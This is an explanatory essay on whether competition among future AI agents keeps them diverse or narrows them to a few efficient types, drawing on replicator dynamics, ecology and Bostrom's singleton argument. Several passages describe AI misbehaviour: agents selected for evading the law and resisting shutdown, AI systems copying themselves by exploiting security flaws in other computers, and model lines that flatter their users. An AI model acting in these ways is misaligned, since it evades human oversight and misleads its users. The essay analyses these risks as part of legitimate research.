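# Does Competition Among Future AI Agents Preserve Diversity or Reduce It to a Few Efficient Types?

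## What would have to stay diverse?

In a multipolar future, many independent agents or groups hold power and none can set the rules for all. The usual opposite is a singleton, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's word for a world with a single decision-making order at the highest level. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) says such an order can prevent any threat to its own supremacy, from inside or outside, and control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the division of territory. Scholars of international relations reserve "multipolar" for a world with more than two centres of power, though some writers, according to the EA Forum (2021), use it for any world with more than one.

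Competition can eliminate a kind of agent as thoroughly as a central authority's decree can. A multipolar future, in which no one has the power to abolish everyone else's way of being, seems safer for diversity than a future under a single authority, but its agents would still compete for resources. Whether that competition would eliminate any kinds of agent depends partly on how selection works and partly on what counts as a "kind".

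Software agents already do business with one another on a small scale. Ramesh (2026) reported in *Crypto Exchange unveils marketplace where AI agents can hire each other* that a cryptocurrency exchange unveiled a network in June 2026 where agents settle tiny payments and build reputations without human help. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) expect in *Virtual Agent Economies* that a vast economy of this sort will emerge unplanned if present trends continue.

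*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) simulates this competition on a small scale. Twenty agents answer arithmetic questions for pay. They all run on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differ only in their system prompts, the instructions the model receives with every question. Each agent starts with 1,000 units of currency, earns 100 for any answer, right or wrong, and pays one unit for every token (a fragment of text) it writes. The pay stands in for customers and the fee for computing power. An agent whose balance drops below zero is replaced by a newcomer with a reworded copy of a prompt from one of the five most profitable survivors. Agents aren't told the rules and get no feedback. Over 25 rounds, average output fell from 309 tokens to 160, and accuracy, which didn't affect pay, fell from 37% to 10%. By the end, the evolved instructions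 included "Silence is mandatory." In eight of ten runs, all the remaining agents descended from a single founder.

In a second market, the experimenters charged nothing for tokens and fined agents 500 units for a wrong answer. Accuracy rose to 94%, output rose to 443 tokens, and an average of 5.1 founding lineages survived, compared with 1.3 in the market with the token fee. Chance accounts for part of these losses. When Pilgrim and colleagues removed two agents a round at random, with no payments, only 6.7 of the twenty lineages remained. The market with the token fee had almost the same turnover, so the gap between 6.7 and 1.3 measures the effect of selection there better than the full drop from twenty does.

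The prompts in this experiment are replicators, which are things that are copied and pass their features on to the copies. Richard Dawkins introduced the term to generalise the idea of the gene, and he held that natural selection cannot happen without replicators. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Replication and Reproduction* (2001) explains that other accounts require only reproduction. This looser condition suits AI well because a new model can inherit much from an old one without being a copy of it. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) accordingly treats modified models as offspring, and a developer's choice of which candidates to keep as the counterpart of reproductive success.

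A type is a class of competitors that share the features under discussion, such as a species, a strategy or an AI design. Its fitness is the rate at which it increases its numbers or resources in a given environment. Fitness depends heavily on the environment. An agent with the token market's average accuracy would lose about 350 units a round in the accuracy market, and an agent as wordy as the accuracy market's average would lose about 343 units a round in the token market. Either would be bankrupt in three rounds.

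### How selection changes shares

Biologists and economists describe this process with the replicator equation, which Peter Taylor and Leo Jonker introduced in 1978. Write pᵢ for the share of the population that belongs to type i, fᵢ for the fitness of that type, and φ for the average fitness of the whole population. Then

dpᵢ/dt = pᵢ (fᵢ − φ).

A type gains share when it does better than average and loses share when it does worse. The average rises as the better types spread, so a type can fall below it without getting any worse. In a simpler version for separate generations, a type's share in the next generation equals its present share times its fitness, divided by the average fitness. *Why there are so many definitions of fitness in models* gives this version as the standard one in population genetics.

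Suppose that two types each hold half of a market and that one has a 1% advantage, with fitness 1.01 against 1. After one generation the fitter type's share is 1.01/2.01, or 50.25%, a change few observers would notice. But the ratio of its share to the other's grows by a factor of 1.01 every generation. A 99% share corresponds to a ratio of 99, which takes ln 99 / ln 1.01, or about 460 generations, to reach. With a 10% advantage it takes 48 generations. With a 1% advantage, a type that starts at one in a million needs about 1,390 generations to reach half the market.

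How long 460 generations take depends on the length of each one. At 25 years each, they take 11,500 years, and at one day each, they take 15 months. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) makes the same point with a model in which many AI generations fit into one human generation. Selection in that model can still be slow when the best type starts out rare or has only a small edge. Variety soon after a competition starts is therefore weak evidence about how it will end.

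The equation also shows that safety in numbers may not last. In a thought experiment, *the polarity problem draft* supposes that each new artificial general intelligence has a 10% chance of sharing humanity's values. If one system defeats all the others, the chance that it shares them is 10%. If twenty survive and their values are independent, the chance that at least one does is 88%. But that figure describes only the starting population. If twenty systems start with equal shares, two of them hold humanity's values, and those values reduce fitness by 1%, the joint share of those two falls from 10% to about 0.1% after 460 generations.

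That result assumes constant fitness and concerns each type's share of the population, not its absolute numbers. In a growing economy, the slower type's numbers may still grow. If two types start with equal shares and grow by 1% and about 2% a generation, the slower one will be nearly a hundred times as numerous after 460 generations, but its share will have fallen from 50% to 1%. Its numbers start to fall only when a limit on computing power or customers makes one type's gain another's loss. Constant fitness is also a special case. *Density games* sets out the general form, in which each type's payoff depends on how common the other types are, and a type that gains an advantage when it becomes rare can last indefinitely. The basic equation also has no source of new types, so a share that reaches zero stays there.

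### Diversity of what?

"Diversity" among agents can refer to their designs, their behaviour, their terminal values (what they want for its own sake), their forms of experience, or the number of separate holders of power. A population of agents can easily be diverse in one of these senses but not in others.

At the end of 2025, most AI agents were built on a few underlying models. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agents and found that nearly all relied on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families, so a flaw in one family could affect many products. Deployed systems show a similar dependence. In *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), 17 of 20 case studies involved closed models, although 59% of the deployed agents in its survey combined more than one model. Agents that share a model can still behave differently. Those of Pilgrim and colleagues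 all ran on one model, but under two different payment rules, one population came to reason carefully and another to give terse guesses.

Agents can keep different values even when competition makes them behave alike. One trading agent might ultimately want to restore rainforests and another to prove theorems, but both need money first, and under hard competition both may spend a century making the same trades. An observer of the market would see one type where there are two. Behaviour can also vary when the values behind it don't, as when an owner with a single aim runs a bank, a shipyard and a law firm to serve it.

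Forms of experience are the kinds of feeling and awareness, if any, that agents have. Suppose a firm replaces software copies of human minds with systems that do the same work but feel nothing. A form of experience would have disappeared, yet output, prices and market shares could stay the same. This is the hardest loss to detect, because it would not appear in market statistics and there is no agreed test for whether a machine feels anything.

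Bostrom pointed out that a singleton need not be monolithic. It could contain an enormous variety of agents with disparate goals, as a liberal democracy does, and it could deliberately maintain different societies within itself. A single holder of power is thus compatible with diverse values, though the diversity lasts only as long as the singleton permits it. Bostrom also allowed that a singleton might form by convergence, if all sufficiently advanced cultures came to accept fundamentally the same values. But if independent powers with identical values count as a singleton, then a multipolar world has diverse values by definition, and no evidence could show whether it keeps them. The claim that a multipolar world preserves diverse values is testable only if one counts powers and values separately.

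### Counting types

Once we have chosen a kind of diversity, we still have to decide how to measure it. A simple count of types gives a type with one member the same weight as a type with a million. Ecologists deal with this by computing an effective number of types, which is the number of equally common types that would give the same value on a diversity index. *Entropy and diversity* (Jost, 2006) argues that this number, rather than the index itself, should be called diversity. Sixteen equally common species are twice as diverse as eight, and the effective number doubles accordingly, but Shannon entropy, the most common index, rises only from 3 to 4 bits.

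The general formula gives what ecologists call Hill numbers:

D = (Σ pᵢ^q)^(1/(1−q)).

The exponent q, or order, sets how much weight common types receive. At order 0, every type counts equally. At order 1, defined as a limit of the formula, each type counts in proportion to its share. At order 2, common types count even more, and at infinite order only the largest type matters. For example, a population might have 100 types, with one holding 90.1% and each of the other 99 holding 0.1%.

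| Order | Calculation | 100 equal types | One type at 90.1%, 99 at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | number of types present | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ) | 100 | 2.18 |
| 2 | 1 / Σ pᵢ² | 100 | 1.23 |
| Infinite | 1 / largest share | 100 | 1.11 |

The count of 100 matters to someone who fears the extinction of rare ways of life, while someone concerned with whose aims will shape the world should find the 1.2 more informative. A hundred types can survive whether many of them flourish or one dominates almost completely. In the experiment by Pilgrim and colleagues, the leading lineage held on average 93% of the final population under the token fee, 47% in the accuracy market and 32% under random removal. The reciprocals of those averages are about 1.1, 2.1 and 3.1, lower than the counts of 1.3, 5.1 and 6.7 surviving lineages.

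All these figures rest on the assumption that distinct types have nothing in common. Leinster and Cobbold, in *Measuring diversity*, objected that this assumption makes six species of barnacle as diverse as six dramatically different species. Their measure replaces each type's share with the sum of all types' shares, each weighted by its similarity to that type, from 0 for nothing in common to 1 for identical. Suppose thirty agent products have equal shares and fall into three families of ten. With a similarity of 0.9 within each family and 0 between families, the effective number of types is 3.3. If the similarity within families is only 0.2, the effective number is 10.7. The kind of diversity being measured depends on how similarity is defined, since two products may share nearly all their model weights and still serve different aims.

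van Dam (2019), in *Diversity and its decomposition into variety, balance and disparity*, found a gap in methods that compare types two at a time. Take three types with three features each. In one arrangement all three share the same feature; in another, each pair shares a different one. Comparison by pairs cannot tell the two apart, whereas van Dam's own measure gives 2.08 for the first and 1.89 for the second, because the first contains more distinct features overall. For AI systems this ranking can mislead in its turn. If the features are software components, the arrangement with the higher score is the one in which a single faulty component brings down all three.

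### Collapse, convergence and turnover

Diversity can fall through collapse or convergence. Collapse occurs when the number of types within one competition falls until one or a few hold nearly everything. Convergence occurs when different lineages become more alike, whether or not any of them disappear.

In Jost's formula, the total diversity of several populations at order 1 is the average diversity within each multiplied by the diversity between them. Suppose ten separate markets of equal size each have ten equally common types, and no type appears in more than one market. Diversity within markets is 10, diversity between them is 10, and the total is 100. If each market collapses to a different single type, diversity within drops to 1 and the total drops to 10. If all the markets instead come to contain the same ten types, diversity within stays at 10, diversity between drops to 1, and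 the total is again 10. Barriers between markets might prevent the second outcome, but they don't stop a collapse within each market.

Agents can become more alike even if none are eliminated. In the tournaments of *CATArena* (2025), coding agents write programs that play games against each other, and they can study their rivals' code between rounds. In Texas hold'em, the average score rose over the rounds while the spread of scores narrowed (the spread's correlation with the round number was −0.81). *CATArena* attributes this pattern to weaker agents copying successful strategies. The evidence is weak because the spread hardly changed in Gomoku, another of the games, and because similar scores do not prove similar play.

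A steady supply of newcomers can also look like lasting diversity. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) models 512 users who choose and instruct AI assistants and tend to imitate more successful peers. Because new variants keep appearing, the population fluctuates around a favoured region instead of settling on one type. A count at any one time could include several variants, even if most were brief departures from that region. In the market with the token fee, about 68 agents passed through the twenty places in each run. Nearly every newcomer had a newly worded prompt, but almost all the agents left at the end belonged to one family. To tell lasting diversity from turnover, researchers have to follow particular types over time and see whether they persist, or make a type rare and see whether it recovers.

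## Why do some expect pluralism and others a few efficient replicators?

In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) gives the best-known argument that competition could strip the world of what people value, but he leaves open whether the default course of evolution is good or bad. He wanted to weaken confidence in what he called the Panglossian view, that evolution will keep leading somewhere good because it has already produced minds, language and science. He pointed out that past success is poor evidence for this, because if life died out early on 99.9% of the planets where it arose, observers on the rest would still see an unbroken record of progress.

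### How competition could remove what people value

Bostrom's argument starts with agents that differ in how much they will give up to multiply. He assumed that some people would turn themselves into software if they could, make many copies, and forgo leisure to make more. They might be few at first, but selection would increase their share. Removing them all in advance would be impractical and unethical. New ones would also keep appearing. Error-correcting codes can make copying almost exact, but minds also change as they learn, upgrade themselves or exchange parts, and perhaps only a completely static society could prevent such changes.

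Selection also requires offspring to resemble their parents. Software meets this condition better than biology does, since a copy starts with the original's skills and preferences and needs no childhood. (The economist Robin Hanson had analysed the economics of copied minds a decade earlier.)

Fast copying makes resources scarce. Average incomes have risen for two centuries because the economy has grown faster than the population. Bostrom attributed this to humans reproducing slowly and wanting fewer children than they could support. Software minds could double in number within days. Suppose they double only once a month while the economy doubles every year, far faster than the world economy ever has. After a year there would be 4,096 times as many minds but only twice the output, so income per mind would be 1/2,048 of what it was. Settling space would not help for long, because territory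 gained at a fixed top speed grows as a power of time while the population grows exponentially. Incomes would fall until most minds could barely pay their running costs.

At that point any trait that takes time and energy is in danger, including humour, friendship, art and play. A rich mind can afford them, but an agent at subsistence that spends a tenth of its income on music can no longer pay for its computing power. Bostrom doubted that selection would preserve song and play as signals of quality, as it preserved the peacock's tail, because software need not reproduce sexually and an auditor could inspect a mind directly at lower cost. Some displays also have no value of their own. Kwakiutl chiefs in the American Northwest, for example, competed by publicly destroying their wealth.

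Bostrom's most extreme case is a rich economy in which nobody is conscious, which he called a "Disneyland without children" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A software mind starts by buying arithmetic from a specialist module, then language, then decisions about its personal life. Modules built to a common standard work together more easily, so competition favours standard parts, and minds that insist on doing everything themselves lose out over time. Eventually the economy might consist of modules and vast assemblies of modules, some of them cleverer than anything alive now. Bostrom compared such assemblies to corporations, which do complicated things but, most people assume, have no feelings beyond those of their members. If none of the assemblies feels anything, nobody will be there to enjoy the wealth.

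This economy could contain many types, including thousands of specialised modules, several rival standards and modules that translate between them, and still have lost every form of experience. The argument also assumes that unconscious systems can do all the work at least as cheaply as conscious ones, for which Bostrom offered no evidence. He conceded that the most efficient bundle of abilities might turn out to be about the size of a human mind, with each module fitted to its neighbours, and claimed only that nobody has good reason to be sure it will.

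People who value music and friendship could spend their own money on them, but Bostrom expected this not to be enough. Stronger agents might rob these people or rewrite the law, and tastes might drift over generations. Each person might also leave others to pay for preserving a way of life they all value.

Bostrom's remedy was to change economic incentives, for example by taxing outsourcing and subsidizing the kinds of mind that people value. But a country that did this alone would grow more slowly than its rivals. If two countries started with equal output and the policy cut one's annual growth from 5% to 4.5%, that country's share of their combined output would fall from 50% to 38% in a century and to under 1% in a thousand years. Bostrom concluded that only a singleton could steer evolution, since it would have no outside competitors.

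Bostrom allowed that bargaining might save some less efficient agents. In a war over resources, they could join the winning coalition, and if its members could bind themselves permanently, perhaps by opening their motives to inspection, the coalition could never turn on them. Plants and animals can't bargain this way. Bostrom also regarded the victorious coalition as a kind of singleton, though reaching it this way would consume resources and be risky.

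### Traps that need no new kind of agent

In Bostrom's scenario, one kind of agent displaces another. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander argued in *Meditations on Moloch* (2014) that competition can do similar damage among agents who all want the same thing. He uses the name of Moloch, an ancient god associated with child sacrifice, for situations in which everyone gives up something valuable to keep up with the others, and all end up worse off.

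One of his examples is a lake with 1,000 fish farms, each of which would earn $1,000 a month in clean water. Each farm's waste costs every farm $1 a month, so without filters nobody earns anything. A filter costs $300 a month. If every farm runs one, each earns $700. A farmer who then switches his filter off earns $999 while the others earn $699, and they soon copy him. The farmers' behaviour converges even though none of them wants a dirty lake, their values don't change, and no careless newcomers drive out the careful farmers.

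Alexander thought that spare resources, physical limits and coordination restrain such races. New technology tends to use up the spare resources and push back the limits, and it can help or harm coordination. Like Bostrom, he thought the way out was a single overseer with human values.

In reply, *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, on the blog Nintil, argues that these traps depend on nearly perfect selfishness and perfect competition, which are rare. People usually deal with the same partners repeatedly, which makes cooperation worthwhile, and they develop norms against ruinous contests. Companies can recognise a destructive race and end it, as PayPal and its rival X.com did by agreeing to merge in 2000. Businesses can also plan ahead, which biological evolution cannot do, and learn from one another anywhere in the world.

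These points count against the idea that competition must consume everything else, but some of them also weaken the case for pluralism. A merger ends a race by removing a competitor, and rapid learning makes the survivors more alike. Repeated dealings also do less to encourage cooperation in a large group. For example, a fish farmer who switches off his filter to punish one polluter also harms 998 others.

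### Who does the selecting?

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, applies evolutionary reasoning to the AI systems that companies build and sell. He uses the biologist Richard Lewontin's conditions for natural selection: members of a population vary, later versions resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. AI systems can meet these conditions without reproducing themselves, because developers adapt old models, reuse training data and imitate successful rivals. If one company tells its agent never to break the law and another tells its agent not to get caught, the second agent has every option the first has and a few more, so Hendrycks expects it to do better in general and to spread. He expects the same of agents that merely appear useful, that are hard to switch off or that gain influence over their users.

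Hendrycks expected many different agents rather than a monoculture, since armies, companies and private users want different things and a team of specialists can outperform a uniform one. But he feared that these varied agents would acquire the same selfish habits, much as separate branches of life evolved eyes. Imitation can also make competitors more alike. In his browser example, Internet Explorer lost its users, and Microsoft built its successor, Edge, on the same technology as Chrome, the more successful rival.

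In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich accepted that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions but denied that selfishness follows. Dog breeding meets those conditions too, and breeders have produced many meek and obedient dogs by killing aggressive ones or keeping them from mating. They have also bred fighting dogs. The result depends on what the breeders want, and so far people decide which AI systems to build, copy and withdraw. Commercial competition need not change that. Airlines have competed for decades while flying became safer, because passengers cared about safety and regulators enforced it.

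An equation due to George Price, which Hendrycks invoked, helps to locate the disagreement. It splits the change in a trait's average value over one generation into two terms:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w Δz)/w̄.

Here z is an agent's value for the trait, w is its fitness, and Δz is the difference in trait value between the agent and its offspring. A bar marks an average over the population. The covariance term measures selection. The other term covers all changes between parent and offspring, including those designers make on purpose.

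A modest amount of deliberate design can outweigh steady selection. Suppose half of all agents have a safeguard and a fitness of 1, while the rest have a fitness of 1.01. Selection alone lowers the safeguard's share by about a quarter of a percentage point per generation. Developers can offset this loss by adding the safeguard to one in 200 of the new agents that would otherwise lack it. If they add it to one in 100, the safeguard's share rises towards 100%.

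But developers compete as well. If those who leave out the safeguard win more customers, selection among developers undoes the work of the careful ones, just as selection among countries undoes a generous policy in Bostrom's argument. Aviation had national and international regulation to limit this problem. Boudry and Friederich conceded that AI may be harder to regulate, because it has so many uses and ways to fail and its inner workings are opaque. They also agreed with Hendrycks that AI systems could become selfish and very dangerous if they copied themselves and competed for many generations without human supervision.

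In 2026 the dispute turned to how close that condition is. In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguished "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction and decide what counts as success, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment and control erodes. They argued that in an ecosystem, selfish replication reliably leads to cheating and parasitism, even in very simple systems. Boudry objected that present AI is still fully domesticated. Their *Reply to Boudry* (2026) cited experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting by exploiting security flaws in other computers.

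Self-copying alone is not evolution, as Müller and colleagues acknowledged. Selection also requires the copies to differ in ways that they pass on. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry replied that a deployed language model has no stake in its own survival because its spread does not depend on how well it deceives anyone. That argument is incomplete if customers choose between models, because a model line that flatters its users may sell better, and its developer may then build the next version from it. Boudry still supported a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, called for measurable thresholds because regulators could not otherwise tell when a deployment is evolvable enough to need such controls.

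Human control of reproduction does not by itself determine whether diversity survives. Breeders produce different breeds when they want different things, but only one when they all want the same thing. Boudry noted that in the wild, parasites almost never wipe out their host populations, and arms races rarely end with one side winning permanently.

### Pluralism under rules

Prominent defenders of a world with many powers do not defend unregulated competition. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argued for speeding up technologies that favour defence over attack, such as protection against pandemics and more secure software. He argued that where defence is easy, small groups can keep their own ways of life without a powerful protector, as in Switzerland, whose mountains helped protect it. In *Balance of power* (2025), he worried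 that technology is removing the inefficiencies that once limited large organisations, and favoured policies that spread technical knowledge and make rival products work together.

Bostrom's step from slower growth to disappearance would fail if defence took few resources. The country whose share of output falls below 1% in a thousand years need not lose any land if nobody can profitably seize it. It would still fall behind in a race for unclaimed resources, and Bostrom counted that as a disaster even if the number of slower agents did not fall.

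Joel Leibo and five colleagues start from moral disagreement in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* (2025). They doubt what they call the axiom of rational convergence, the assumption that rational people would agree on a single ethics if they talked long enough under ideal conditions. They propose managing conflict through institutions, with many centres of authority governing AI systems that suit their context and community and adapt as norms change. Their view gives a reason to expect that argument alone won't make everyone agree, but communities that never persuade one another can still grow at different rates, and one may crowd out the rest.

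*Better Futures* (2025), a series of essays from the research group Forethought, considers the possibility that values could last too long. Advanced AI could enforce an institution's founding rules indefinitely, and exact digital copies could keep those rules from drifting. The values of those in power when such technology arrives might then persist even if later competition would have favoured others. That would preserve diversity only if people with many different values held power at the time.

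Bostrom and the pluralists disagree less than their terms suggest. His singleton could be a stable alliance of leading powers, or even a widely shared moral code with its own means of enforcement. A lasting balance of power also needs a rule against conquest that holds everywhere. If that rule were secure enough to prevent any challenge, Bostrom could call the arrangement a singleton. In practice, they disagree about whether independent powers can maintain such a rule when none of them can impose it on the others.

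### The premises in dispute

Much of the disagreement is about facts, such as how many niches, or distinct ways for agents to make a living, there will be. If all agents compete for the same computing power and can do the same work, the less efficient will probably lose. If no design is best at everything, specialists can coexist, as Hendrycks expected. Even if there are many niches, none may suit minds like ours, which is why Bostrom wanted to deliberately create or protect one that does.

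People also disagree about how strong selection will be. While incomes stay well above subsistence, agents can keep costly habits for a long time. Nintil observed that innovation freed rich countries from the Malthusian trap and that their fertility rates have fallen below two. Bostrom thought this escape might be temporary, because human preferences have not yet adapted to birth control and rapid copying would remove the delays of human reproduction. He cited the Hutterites, a religious community opposed to birth control, who averaged nine children per woman.

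Selection reduces the variation it acts on, so whether diversity lasts depends on where new variation comes from. Engineers can make random copying errors extremely rare in software, but learning and design can produce new variation much faster than such errors would. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research noted that evolvable AI could pass on acquired traits and improve by design without waiting for useful mutations. Designers might explore many new forms or copy the market leader.

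Returns to scale determine whether an early lead grows. Suppose an actor's resources x grow according to dx/dt = a xᵏ, where a is the same for everyone. If k is 1, an actor twice as large as its rival stays twice as large. If k is 1.1, the larger actor's percentage growth rate is about 7% higher than its rival's, and it pulls away. If k is 0.9, its growth rate is about 7% lower, and the rival catches up. In this model, Buterin's worry about large organisations is that technology will push k above 1.

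It is also unclear whether an agent's terminal values affect its fitness. Bostrom assumed that agents who enjoy art and leisure spend resources on them and so grow more slowly. But Carl Shulman and Paul Christiano have argued that a patient agent could compete as hard as any other now and pursue its own aims later. Selection would then favour patience and competence while leaving many different aims in place. Those aims would shape the world only if competition eased enough for agents to start pursuing them.

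## When can competitors coexist, and when does one exclude the rest?

Ecologists have studied how many ways of making a living a place can support since the 1930s. In early experiments described in *The Struggle for Existence* (1934), the Moscow zoologist Georgii Gause grew single-celled animals of the genus *Paramecium* in glass tubes containing a few cubic centimetres of salt solution. He fed them a bacterium that doesn't multiply in that solution. Every day he spun the tubes in a centrifuge and replaced the old liquid with new liquid containing a standard dose of bacteria, so the food supply stayed constant. He also took out a tenth of each population, counted the animals and destroyed them.

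Grown alone, *P. aurelia* and *P. caudatum* each multiplied until food ran short and then held roughly steady. Grown together, both increased at first. In the simplest version of the experiment, they were eating all the available food by the fifth day, and after that *P. caudatum* declined and *P. aurelia* took over its share. Gause attributed this to the daily removal of a tenth of each population. *P. aurelia* multiplied faster, with a growth coefficient of 1.12 a day against 0.79, so each day it replaced its losses and also took a little of the other's food. In all these experiments, one species entirely displaced the other.

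Waste from the bacteria in the tubes held *P. caudatum* back, so *P. aurelia* was not simply the better competitor. When Gause and two colleagues used a different food, they found that *P. caudatum* multiplied faster but *P. aurelia* tolerated waste better. The likely winner therefore depended on whether food shortage or waste build-up limited growth more.

In *The Principles of Biocoenology*, Gause reported that a different pair, *P. aurelia* and *P. bursaria*, coexisted stably in tubes containing both bacteria and yeast. *P. aurelia* fed more on the bacteria floating near the top and *P. bursaria* on the yeast that settled at the bottom, though either could live anywhere in the tube. The mixture returned to the same proportions after limited disturbances, but once *P. bursaria* was too abundant, its waste kept *P. aurelia* from recovering.

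Later accounts of this result differ on which species coexisted with *P. bursaria*. Macmillan's *Competitive Exclusion or Coexistence?*, a textbook figure, shows *P. caudatum*. Pritchard, Porter and Montagnes (2016), in *Did Gause Have a Yeast Infection?*, found that *P. aurelia* swallowed yeast but could not grow on it, and concluded that bacteria had contaminated Gause's yeast cultures. The coexisting species may therefore have divided their food less neatly than he thought.

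### The exclusion principle

In *The Competitive Exclusion Principle*, the ecologist Garrett Hardin (1960) summarized the idea as "Complete competitors cannot coexist." He argued that if two populations that do not interbreed occupy the same niche in the same territory, and one multiplies even slightly faster than the other, the faster one will completely displace the slower. In practice, biologists leave out the condition about growth rates because they assume that no two things in the real world are precisely equal, an assumption Hardin called the axiom of inequality.

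He illustrated the principle with a bank that has two depositors and pays one 2% interest and the other 2.01%. Whenever their combined savings reach two million dollars, the bank seizes one million, taking from each in proportion to his balance. As in the replicator equation, the small advantage compounds until the depositor with the higher rate has everything.

The bank example also assumes that total wealth is capped, that the same depositor always gets the better rate, and that the bank takes the same fraction from rich and poor. If it took a sufficiently larger fraction from whoever was richer, both depositors could keep their accounts. Hardin also had to assume that a penny cannot be divided, because otherwise the poorer depositor's balance would shrink without ever reaching zero. In nature, the indivisible unit is the individual organism.

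Hardin denied that experiments could test the competitive exclusion principle by itself. If one species dies out, the result agrees with the principle. If both survive, a believer looks for a difference between them and can always find one. He compared it to Newton's first law, which physicists test only as part of a larger theory. Lamont Cole, in *Competitive Exclusion* (1960), replied within months that ecologists had no need to believe the principle as usually formulated, and that such a trite maxim could lead them to neglect important evidence. Both had a point, because the principle cannot predict much until somebody measures what the competitors need and how they affect each other. For more than a decade, Thomas Park kept two species of flour beetle together in closed containers. One species always died out, but under some conditions it was not always the same species, even when he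 controlled those conditions carefully.

David Tilman later replaced the vague "same niche" with something measurable. As Simha (2022) puts his rule, when several species compete for one resource, the species that can persist at the lowest level of that resource outcompetes the others. Suppose a type grows at a rate g(R) when the resource stands at level R, and loses members at a rate m. It will go on increasing, and eating, until the resource falls to the level R* at which

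g(R*) = m.

If a rival needs more than this to replace its losses, it declines.

A common formula for growth is g(R) = rR/(K + R), where r is the highest possible growth rate and K is the resource level that allows half of it. If a type loses a fraction m of its members each day, the resource level it needs to keep its numbers steady is R* = Km/(r − m). Suppose a fast type has r = 1 and K = 9, and a thrifty type has r = 0.5 and K = 2. When the resource is plentiful, the fast type grows almost twice as quickly. But if both lose 10% of their members a day, the fast type needs a resource level of 1 and the thrifty type needs only 0.5, so the thrifty type wins. If losses rise to 40% a day, the levels become 6 and 8, and the fast type wins, even though neither type has changed.

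Gause's figures fit the rule. If growth slows in proportion to the food already taken, as he assumed, *P. aurelia* could replace the daily loss of a tenth when about 9% of the food was still unclaimed, while *P. caudatum* needed about 13%. Experiments on species he didn't pair also support the rule. *Ingredients for protist coexistence* tested *P. bursaria*, which carries green algae inside its cells, both with its algae and after they had been removed. *P. bursaria* coexisted with a competitor for the same bacteria when it had its algae, but one species excluded the other when it didn't. Both outcomes agreed with the resource levels that each species had reached when it grew alone. The algae probably feed their host, giving it a food source that the competitor lacks.

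More types can persist when there are several resources, but in simple theory the number of types should not exceed the number of limiting resources. At a steady state, each type's growth must exactly balance its losses. This gives one equation per type, and the only unknowns are the resource levels. Five types living on three resources would have to satisfy five equations with three unknowns, which is possible only by coincidence.

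### The paradox of the plankton

Drifting algae seem to break this rule. G. Evelyn Hutchinson (1961), in *The Paradox of the Plankton*, pointed out that tens of species can live in a small volume of well-stirred water, even though nearly all of them need light, carbon dioxide and the same few minerals. Competition should still matter there, because when researchers add nutrients to natural waters in summer, they find that the algae had been severely short of them.

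Hutchinson's main answer was that the competition never finishes. He compared the time one species needs to replace another with the time the seasons take to change conditions significantly. If replacement is much faster, as with laboratory animals or some bacteria, one species wins before conditions change. If it is much slower, as with birds and mammals, competitors live through the whole range of conditions, and the one that does best over that range wins. Organisms with generations of days or weeks, including most plankton, fall between these extremes, and conditions come to favour a different species before any one has eliminated the others.

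He saw a weakness in this. If competition among plankton were always interrupted before it finished, some species should occasionally disappear by chance, yet diatoms in the mud of Linsley Pond in Connecticut show the same dominant species living together for centuries or millennia. Interrupting competition also doesn't by itself protect the weaker species. If one type multiplies by 1.2 in wet years and 0.9 in dry ones, and its rival by 1.1 and 0.95, the first gains about 3% on the rival over each wet year and dry year combined, regardless of their order. *Co-existence in phytoplankton*, a study of two reservoirs, notes that under current theory, species in a disturbed environment still need different niches to coexist.

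Fluctuations can protect a rare type if it keeps enough of its gains from good years through the bad ones. In 1981 Peter Chesson and Robert Warner analysed a model in which adults hold territories and the young compete for vacant ones. Suppose a tenth of the adults die each year, and a rare species produces four times as many young per adult as its common rival in one year and a quarter as many in the next. It multiplies by 0.9 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.3 in the good year and by 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.925 in the bad year, so it grows by 20% over the two years. Its rival would have the same advantage if it became rare. But if every adult died each year, the rare species would multiply by 4 and then by a quarter, ending where it began. Dormant seeds and resting spores limit the damage of bad years in the same way as long-lived adults.

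Hutchinson and Robert MacArthur also worked out that a predator can let two competitors coexist if it limits only one of them, or if each has a predator of its own. In *Food Web Complexity and Species Diversity* (1966), Robert Paine described removing starfish, which ate mussels and barnacles among other things, from a rocky shore in Washington State. Mussels took over the rock, and the number of species he was following fell from fifteen to eight. A predator helps competitors coexist only if it limits the likely winner most. In Gause's simplest tubes, the predator *Didinium* ate every *Paramecium* and then starved.

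Some competitors also keep conditions changing without any outside disturbance. The argument from equations and unknowns assumes that populations settle down. *Coexistence of Species Competing for Shared Resources* (Armstrong and McGehee, 1976) showed that earlier proofs also assumed that each species' growth rate rises in a straight line with its resources. Without that assumption, Armstrong and McGehee built a model in which any number of species could coexist on four resources. Their 1980 paper showed how cycles can sustain such mixtures. If the thrifty type from the earlier example depends on a living food supply, it may eat so much that the food repeatedly crashes and recovers. The fast type can then gain during the peaks. But if the fast type becomes common and the food settles at a steady level, the thrifty type gains again.

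Jef Huisman and Franz Weissing applied this idea to plankton in *Biodiversity of Plankton by Species Oscillations and Chaos* (1999). They simulated algae competing for nutrients that arrived at a constant rate. With three nutrients, the species could replace one another in an endless cycle, and as many as nine coexisted. With five nutrients, twelve species coexisted in irregular fluctuations that never repeated. In principle, then, many species can coexist without help from weather or predators, but this depends on the species having suitable nutrient requirements and consuming the nutrients in suitable proportions. Many other combinations of species end in exclusion.

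### Trade-offs that put everyone level

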